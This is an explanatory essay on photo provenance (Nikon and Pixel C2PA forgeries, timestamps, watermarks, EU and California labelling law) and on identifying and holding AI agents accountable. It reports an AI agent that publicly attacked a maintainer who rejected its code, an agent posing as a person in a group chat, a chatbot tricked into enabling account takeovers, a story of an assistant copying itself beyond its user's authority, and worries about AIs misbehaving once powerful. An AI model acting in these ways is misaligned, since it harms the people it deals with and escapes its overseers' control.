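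1. He photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with a Z6III that did not sign its pictures.
2. He moved the memory card to a second Z6III that did.
3. He chose the first picture as the base for a double exposure and took the second shot with the lens cap on.
4. The black frame added nothing, so the result looked just like the first picture. The second camera signed it as its own, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking page accepted it.

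*Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (Nikon Rumors, 2025) presented a user's account of the flaw on 3 September, about a week after Nikon announced the feature. The user soon got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, not a photo of a screen showing it.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates on their cameras, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign photos. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

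As on the web, the revocation worked only if the checker looked for it. Heise's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures. Honest owners were harmed either way, because a site that ignored the revocation approved their photos and the forgeries alike, while a site that respected it could reject all their photos. A website owner can fix this problem with a new certificate, but a photographer can't go back and retake pictures of a news event. Few people were probably affected because the feature was so new, but a similar fault in a camera that had signed news photos for five years would cast doubt on all of them.

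Google's Pixel Camera app has failed too, although it has the highest rating C2PA has defined so far for the security of products that sign files. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August, includes an AI-generated picture that the checking page accepted as an unedited photo from the app. Buchanan also posted an AI-generated YouTube video that received the "captured with a camera" notice. Google apparently removed the notice, so he posted another video.

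The app's private key never left the phone's secure chip, but Buchanan had full control of the phone's software and could make the chip sign whatever he wanted, much as DigiNotar's intruder did with its signing device. He argues that manufacturers can't realistically repair the underlying hardware weaknesses in phones people already own. He also points out that governments and forensic companies collect undisclosed ways to break into phones. Some of the people with the most to gain from a forged photo may therefore be among the best equipped to make one.

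### What a trusted timestamp adds

A camera's own clock is weak evidence of when a photo was taken, because its owner or a thief can change it. To get a trusted timestamp, the device sends a hash of the record to an independent time service, which adds the current time and signs both.

Suppose Maria took her flood picture on 3 May and a thief copied her camera's key on 10 May. If her record has a trusted timestamp from 3 May, viewers can reject everything stamped after 10 May and still accept her picture. Without a trusted timestamp, the thief could backdate his forgeries to 3 May, and viewers would have to reject her picture too. Browser makers use timestamps from public logs in a similar way when they phase out a certificate authority.

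Timestamps also let people verify a picture after its certificate expires. Websites can keep renewing short-lived certificates, but people may want to check a photograph decades later. A timestamp can show that the camera signed the photograph while the certificate was still valid, so camera makers could use short-lived certificates too.

This works only if somebody knows when the problem began. The Z6III had been able to sign other cameras' pictures since the feature arrived, so no date separated genuine photos from forged ones. A viewer could have accepted everything stamped before Horshack's first post, but only by assuming nobody else had found the trick earlier. In the Canon and Nikon cases of 2010 and 2011, nobody could say when the first key had leaked.

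An ordinary timestamp also proves only that a picture existed by a certain time. Somebody could get a fresh stamp today for a picture of last year's flood. Apple's system, Reference Image, also establishes the earliest time the picture could have been taken. The iPhone requests a signed token from Apple's time service every 15 minutes on average and stores the latest one. It requests another after taking the picture. If the first token is stamped 14:00 and the second 14:09, the shutter opened between those times.

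Reference Image arrived in September 2026 as an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The sensor signs the raw image data before the phone's operating system handles it, which is meant to prevent the kind of forgery Buchanan made on Android. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable picture, though Apple says no one at the company can see it. Apple also says that it can revoke a fraudulent image without revealing who took it, and that outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone.

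These descriptions come from Apple, and outsiders have had little time to attack the product. Before the launch, Buchanan expected that Apple's control over both hardware and software would help, and that attackers might photograph screens instead. One company also makes the camera, runs the time service and judges what is genuine. Users in China and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could not take Reference Images at launch, according to Gizmodo's *Apple Launches Feature to Prove iPhone 18 Photos Are Not AI-Generated*.

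### What the law requires

The audit results of 2025 and 2026 came from voluntary promises, and laws in the EU and California now require more. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems must mark AI output in a form that machines can read, and people who use those systems professionally must clearly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest (SCL, *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice*, 2025). A summer amendment gave providers extra time to mark the output of systems already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

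California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and adds duties in stages. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) covers the duties that apply now, and BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summarises the later ones.

| Start | Place | Who | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Professional users of AI | Label deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest |
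| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new AI systems | Put machine-readable marks on audio, images, video and text |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of AI systems on the market before August | The same marks |
| 2 August 2026 | California | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer a visible one, and supply a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect records in the files they distribute and show users what they contain |
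| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add a hidden disclosure to what they capture |

The EU's rules therefore reached older systems only this week (iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026). Breaking them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026).

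Article 50 doesn't require social networks to preserve an AI company's mark. California's platform rule addresses that gap, and tests from the past year suggest that it could matter more than any of the companies' promises. It applies to social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements* adds that users must be able to inspect the record. But the California act covers images, video and audio, not text, and neither law will stop a criminal from running an unmarked generator on his own computer.

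### Watermarks that survive a screenshot

Supporters of Content Credentials answer the problem of lost records with a watermark hidden in the picture itself. In a simplified version, a generator uses a secret key to pick one million of a picture's twelve million pixels. It makes half of them one level brighter on a scale of 0 to 255 and the other half one level darker, a change nobody can see.

Anyone with the key can compare the average brightness of the two groups of pixels. In an unmarked picture whose pixels typically vary by about 50 levels, the two averages would rarely differ by more than 0.3. In the marked picture they differ by about 2. Saving the picture in another format changes many pixels slightly, so the hash no longer matches, but an average over half a million pixels hardly changes. Real watermarks use coarser patterns because heavy compression can smooth away changes to single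 pixels.

Google's watermark, SynthID, now appears in output from Google's AI tools and in images from ChatGPT, Gizmodo reports, and Apple has announced support for it. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it can contain a reference number. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining the two, so that a watermark that survives a screenshot can lead the viewer to the full record stored elsewhere.

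With this combination, the hash can't confirm the match because the screenshot is a different file, so the viewer has to judge whether the two pictures are similar enough. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that security researchers have found an attacker can design a picture to match a genuine one's record. A picture can also have an AI generator's watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. A careful editor would investigate that contradiction, but a site that checks only the manifest would miss it.

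Someone also has to be able to read the watermark. The Washington Post reported that in October 2025 the public could not use the detectors for OpenAI's and Google's watermarks. California's requirement of a free detection tool should help, but if each company has its own tool, checking a picture of unknown origin would be tedious.

### What a valid record leaves open

A valid signature from a camera that hasn't been tampered with doesn't show that a scene was real. Actors can stage a riot, a photographer can leave the peaceful half of a street out of the frame, and anyone can give a genuine picture a false caption. A legitimate signer can also sign a misleading claim. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that some promoters have overstated what C2PA delivers, which may lead politicians and the public to trust it too much.

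Supporters mostly accept this. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label, which lists what is in a product without judging it. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) argues that a valid record lets readers tell a source they trust from an impostor, so its value depends on whether they trust the signer. This argument works well for organisations with a reputation to protect. The British government began a trial on some of its material in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. If people learn to expect a record on official videos and notice when it is missing, a forged ministerial announcement becomes easier to expose.

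A missing record is currently very weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and 5% of the 900 genuine photos carry a camera's record. Then 955 pictures have no such record, and about 10.5% of those are AI-generated, hardly more than the 10% in the whole feed. If 95% of genuine photos had a record, only 145 pictures would lack one, and 69% of those would be AI-generated.

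Wider adoption of Content Credentials would make a missing record informative, but would also cast suspicion on people with old cameras and on photographers who remove the record to stay safe. Arosha Bandara of the Open University told The Washington Post that in one possible dystopia, people must mistrust every picture until somebody proves it real.

Photographers may have strong reasons to remove Content Credentials. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The record could help someone identify her, even though she never used AI. C2PA does not require a photographer's name, and WITNESS generally supports transparency rules, so the danger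 comes mainly from how companies build their products and what they collect by default.

A file's record also contains no information about the account that posts it. Someone running a thousand fake accounts could make each look more human by posting genuine, properly signed holiday photos. Maria needs another credential to show that she, rather than a program acting in her name, posted the flood picture.

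## When an AI agent holds the credential

A personhood credential on Maria's account would show the social network that an issuer had enrolled a real person, but not who posted the flood picture. She may have enrolled a year ago, and an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, may have posted the picture while she slept.

### Enrolment and presence

An agent may pose as a person. DiResta describes a man who gave an agent access to his WhatsApp account, where it replied in a group chat on his behalf. Its writing did not sound like him, and it admitted to being a bot when asked. The moderator removed it and restricted the group to humans. A personhood credential on the account would not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a real person.

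Other agents act openly on someone's behalf. For example, a clearly labelled AI notetaker joined a webinar that DiResta ran. People who deal with such an agent need to know whose it is and what it may do, rather than proof that it is human. That calls for delegation, in which a person grants software limited authority that can be revoked.

An agent may also use a credential that its operator has stolen or rented, like the accounts in Idena's pools. The person who enrolled is real but has no say in what the agent does. Delegation offers little protection, since an operator who has the person's secret can sign the grants himself.

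Software could check that the enrolled person is present, for example by comparing a new selfie with the picture from an Orb. This would catch the agent in the chat and most thieves, but it wouldn't stop a seller who takes selfies for a fee, and few people would put up with it for every message.

### MJ Rathbun

In 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the project, rejected the change. The account then tracked down his website and published a blog post that complained of a "gatekeeping mindset", commented on his other work, and called him weak, defensive and insecure.

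MJ Rathbun was an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. Its instructions described it as a "scientific programming God". DiResta writes that its operator was difficult to identify and never had to take responsibility.

The post said that an AI agent had submitted the code, so Shambaugh would have learned nothing new from a test of humanness. He did not know the name of the person running the agent. The table shows what different requirements could have done to identify that person.

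| Requirement | What it would have changed | What it would have left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A personhood credential for each account on the code-sharing site | A ban would have stopped the operator from opening another account with the same credential | He could have given the credential to the agent, and Shambaugh would have learned only that some person had enrolled |
| An anonymous delegation credential | The project could have limited all of the operator's agents together | His name would have stayed secret |
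| A presence check for each code proposal | A person would have had to approve the proposal | He might have approved it without reading it, and the blog post needed no approval |
| A list of vouched contributors, as in Vouch | Software could have closed the proposal automatically | The agent could still have written an angry post about that |
| A registry of agents' owners | Shambaugh or a court could have found out who was responsible | An operator who registered under a false name would have stayed hidden |

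The worst harm happened on a blog, where people can usually publish without showing a credential, and few would want to change that. But a registry could have helped even without controlling who may publish, because an operator who expected Shambaugh to find him might have given the agent more careful instructions.

### How agents identify themselves now

Many organisations don't give their agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. If ten agents share one key, nobody can tell from the key which of them deleted a file, and withdrawing the key stops all ten.

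Some companies now have their AI agents sign their web requests. The company publishes a public key at a known address on its own site. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The visited site fetches the public key and checks the signature. The signature is better than the name programs have traditionally sent with their requests, which anyone can fake. It identifies the company that runs the agent but not the customer who gave it the task.

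A customer can give an agent access to her own accounts through OAuth, as she can with a photo shop. To protect against copied tokens, the issuer can bind each one to a key:

1. The agent generates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token.
2. The issuer puts a hash of that public key in the token and signs it.
3. With every request, the agent sends the token and a fresh signature over the address, the time and a random number.
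4. The service checks that the signature matches the key in the token and that it hasn't seen the random number before.

A thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it because he can't make the signature. But if he controls the agent's computer, he can still get it to sign, as Buchanan did with his phone.

An attacker can also talk an agent into misusing access it legitimately has. DiResta reports that scammers asked Meta's AI chatbot for "assistance", and it added their email addresses to other people's accounts. The scammers then reset the passwords and took over the accounts, which a stronger credential for the chatbot would not have prevented.

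Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, laws and guidelines relevant to agents' identity. They rated only one approach, a family of short-lived credentials for running programs, as ready for use. Those credentials show which program is making a request, but not what it is allowed to do or what it will do next. The same agent can respond differently to the same input, and new instructions can change its behaviour without changing its credential.

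### One purchase, from grant to withdrawal

Suppose Maria asks an agent to buy a pump for the pharmacy's flooded cellar. The following steps combine features of several current designs.

1. Her wallet app turns the request into a grant for one water pump, at most $200, until midnight on Friday. The grant also contains the agent's public key. Maria reads the terms on her phone and approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the grant.
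2. The agent finds a pump for $180. It sends the shop an order, which it signs with its own key, and a copy of the grant.
3. The shop checks both signatures, and checks that the key in the grant is the one that signed the order. It then compares the item, price and date with Maria's terms.
4. The shop asks the wallet provider whether the grant is still valid. The provider confirms that it is and marks it as used, so a second shop would get a refusal.
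5. The shop charges a stand-in card number that works only for this purchase. It keeps the grant as evidence that Maria authorised the order.

If a neighbour lends Maria a pump on Wednesday, before the agent has found one, she withdraws the grant in her app. The provider marks it as withdrawn, and any shop that checks will turn the agent away. If she withdraws it after step 5, it is too late, and she has to return the pump like any other customer.

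Web certificates failed at the equivalent of step 4, because browsers accepted a certificate even when they got no answer. A shop has more reason to wait for the answer if it bears the loss from an unauthorised order. If the shop doesn't ask, Friday's deadline and the $200 limit still contain the damage.

The steps become harder to follow if the agent hands part of the job to other agents. The usual rule is that no grant in the chain may be wider than the one before it, but that isn't enough to protect Maria's budget. If her agent grants two helpers $200 each, neither grant is wider than hers, but together the helpers could spend $400, so somebody has to keep a running total of their spending. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no standard in use lets a shop verify a longer chain.

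### World ID for Agents and its competitors

In March 2026 World launched a beta of AgentKit, a toolkit that lets people connect their World ID to AI agents. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that AgentKit became part of World's package for banks in October, along with the Zoom badge. Some coverage of that launch, including Webrazzi's *Sam Altman'ın World'ünden bankalara özel kimlik doğrulama çözümü* (2026), uses the label "World ID for Agents".

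Browserbase, which supplies web browsers for AI agents, explains how its customers set up AgentKit. A person verifies herself at an Orb and then registers the address of her agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain. The wallet has its own key pair, so the agent can prove it controls the wallet by signing a message. A website looks up the wallet and learns that a verified person registered it, but not who she is.

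This proves that a real human registered the wallet, though Browserbase says it proves that "a real human is behind this agent". The lookup gives the same result even if that person has since sold their World ID or an intruder has copied the wallet's key. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, described the product as helping bots "borrow a person's humanity".

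Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* lists OpenClaw among the programs that AgentKit supports. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had a World ID, he could therefore have used AgentKit to show matplotlib's maintainers that a verified but anonymous person was behind the agent.

One person can register several agents. A World spokesperson quoted by MEXC says a site can let someone run several agents and still enforce its limits for each human. But reusing a wallet reduces privacy, because two sites that see the same wallet can tell they are dealing with the same agent. A personhood credential would give each site a different tag.

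Competing products mostly aim to show who authorised an agent. *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet* (Jadhav, 2026) reports a trial in which an agent presents an identity credential when it proposes a transaction. This approach suits payments, where somebody may have to answer for a mistake, better than an anonymous forum. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for agents and that Microsoft has expanded its security controls for agents inside companies.

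These products don't share a format, and a shop is unlikely to support a dozen of them. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, has started work on common standards. One of its supporters says the hard part is "binding human intent to agent action", since the cryptography already exists.

### Limits for each person

A website that can recognise all of one person's agents can give them a shared allowance. For example, the AI search service Exa gives each verified human 100 free requests a month across all their agents, then charges for each request (Exa, *What is AgentKit?*).

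Suppose Maria has three agents. In November the first makes 60 requests and the second makes 30, which leaves 10 of her 100 free requests. The third then makes 50, so it gets 10 free and pays for 40. Adding a fourth agent wouldn't give her more free requests. The table compares this rule with one that gives each agent its own 100 requests.

| User | Free requests with a limit for each agent | Free requests with a limit for each person |
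| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria, with 3 agents | 300 | 100 |
| A marketer with 1,000 agents | 100,000 | 100 |
| A marketer with 1,000 agents and 50 bought World IDs | 100,000 | 5,000 |

The last row shows how bought credentials weaken the limit. In 2023 traders sold World IDs for $30 or less. If a search would otherwise cost one cent, each extra ID saves the marketer $1 a month, so a $30 ID would take 30 months to pay off and isn't worth buying. If he could instead buy one concert ticket per person and resell it for a $50 profit, the first ticket would more than cover the ID.

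Sites can therefore charge a fee as well. According to AlexaBlockchain, AgentKit lets a site ask an agent for a payment, a proof of a human, or both. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World engineer argues that ticket sales need both, because a wealthy buyer with a thousand agents would pay the fee a thousand times. The engineer also says that proof of human provides "absolute uniqueness", which the trade in World IDs contradicts. Sellers of scarce goods need a limit per person, but the more valuable the goods are, the more reason buyers have to pay other people for the use of their IDs.

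### Approving each action or granting a limit

Maria's grant for the pump lets the agent act later without her. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, she would instead approve each purchase with Face ID (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases*). The wallet was first offered to eligible ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

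Approving each purchase lets Maria catch a mistake before she pays for it. But if her agents make 40 requests a day and she spends 15 seconds reading each one, approvals take ten minutes a day. Tapping without reading would take little more than a minute. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she would see one about every 25 days, after approving hundreds that were fine, and by then she would probably have stopped reading.

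ChatGPT Wallet is too new for good evidence on how carefully people check these requests. Evidence from earlier systems isn't encouraging. Few Debian developers questioned Martin Krafft's odd identity card, and criminals in Estonia trick people into approving logins. Otsuka and colleagues concluded that an OpenID Foundation proposal, which relies on sending requests to a person's device for approval, can't keep up with the pace at which agents work.

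A better arrangement is for the agent to ask for approval only when a purchase is large or hard to reverse. If Maria sets the threshold at $50, she might get two requests a day and have time to read both. She also needs a daily spending limit, because an agent under an attacker's influence could otherwise make 38 purchases of $49 each, or $1,862, without asking. With a limit of $100 a day, an attacker she notices after three days has taken at most $300.

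The approval screen matters as much as the fingerprint because, as with South Korea's bank transfers, it can show one thing while the user approves another. This could happen without any malicious software if the screen shows the agent's own summary. For example, a deceptive web page might lead the agent to order gift cards and describe them as a pump. The wallet should therefore show the item and price from an offer that the shop has signed.

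Different presence checks also prove different things. A phone may hold several people's fingerprints, so a fingerprint shows only that someone registered on that phone approved the purchase. A selfie that software compares with the enrolment picture shows that the person who enrolled is there, unless someone has faked it. Requiring a selfie for each approval makes renting identities more expensive. An operator who needs ten approvals a day for each of 50 rented identities would have to get 500 selfies a day from 50 people, compared with one selfie per person under a standing grant.

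### Who is liable

Ordinary law can deal with some harm that software causes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was easy in one respect, because the chatbot clearly belonged to Air Canada.

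Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others insist they followed his instructions, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

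Under one proposal, AI agents would have a "thin" identity that lets the law trace each of their actions to a human, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. They would also have a "thick" identity, which would sort AIs into stable units that the law can penalise directly, because people won't be able to supervise everything their agents do.

One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AIs. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, but it could act only by presenting a digital certificate. The AI in charge would give narrower permissions to the agents below it. A court could trace any action to the company and then to its owners, who would be legally required to identify themselves. The owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

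*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes time-limited grants that tie an agent's actions to a responsible person and to collateral set aside in advance. Other scholars would hold the people who use agents or the developers of the AI models liable.

| Who pays | Main objection |
| --- | --- |
| The person who runs the agent | He may be impossible to find, or may have had no way to foresee what the agent did |
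| The developer of the AI model | It can't supervise every use, or recall a model that anyone can download |
| The person who runs the agent, from collateral | The collateral may not cover the harm, and people with little money may not be able to use agents |
| The A-corp, and sometimes its owners | A company with few assets can't pay much |

The A-corp also depends on AIs responding to the threat of losing money. Arbel and colleagues argue that almost any goal requires resources, so an AI that runs a company would avoid costly lawsuits whether or not it cared about the law. That threat wouldn't deter an AI that expected to escape the penalty. Their article also discusses the worries that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and that AI-run companies might gradually take control of the economy away from people. They answer the complaint that they treat software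 as a person by saying that their case is practical and doesn't require AIs to be conscious.

Holding owners responsible requires a record of who they are, and Arbel and colleagues include a registry in their plan. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and the people most likely to cause trouble have the least reason to register. California's 2018 law on bots also supports this doubt. It left disclosure to the operators, and DiResta found no reported case of its enforcement.

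A registry would therefore need relying parties to refuse unregistered agents, as browsers refuse websites with unknown certificates. Banks, shops and large platforms could do this. An operator could still pay someone else to register in his place, so courts would need to be able to identify the actual operator behind the registered name.

Privacy is the harder objection. A public registry would let anyone connect a person to everything her agents did, including asking about an illness or contacting a journalist. A registrar could instead keep names secret, give each site a different tag for the same person, and reveal a name only under a court order. But the registrar could still trace people across sites, a power that designers of personhood credentials have tried to deny to every issuer. The case for allowing such tracing is stronger for agents that spend money or sign contracts than for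 agents that only read and write.
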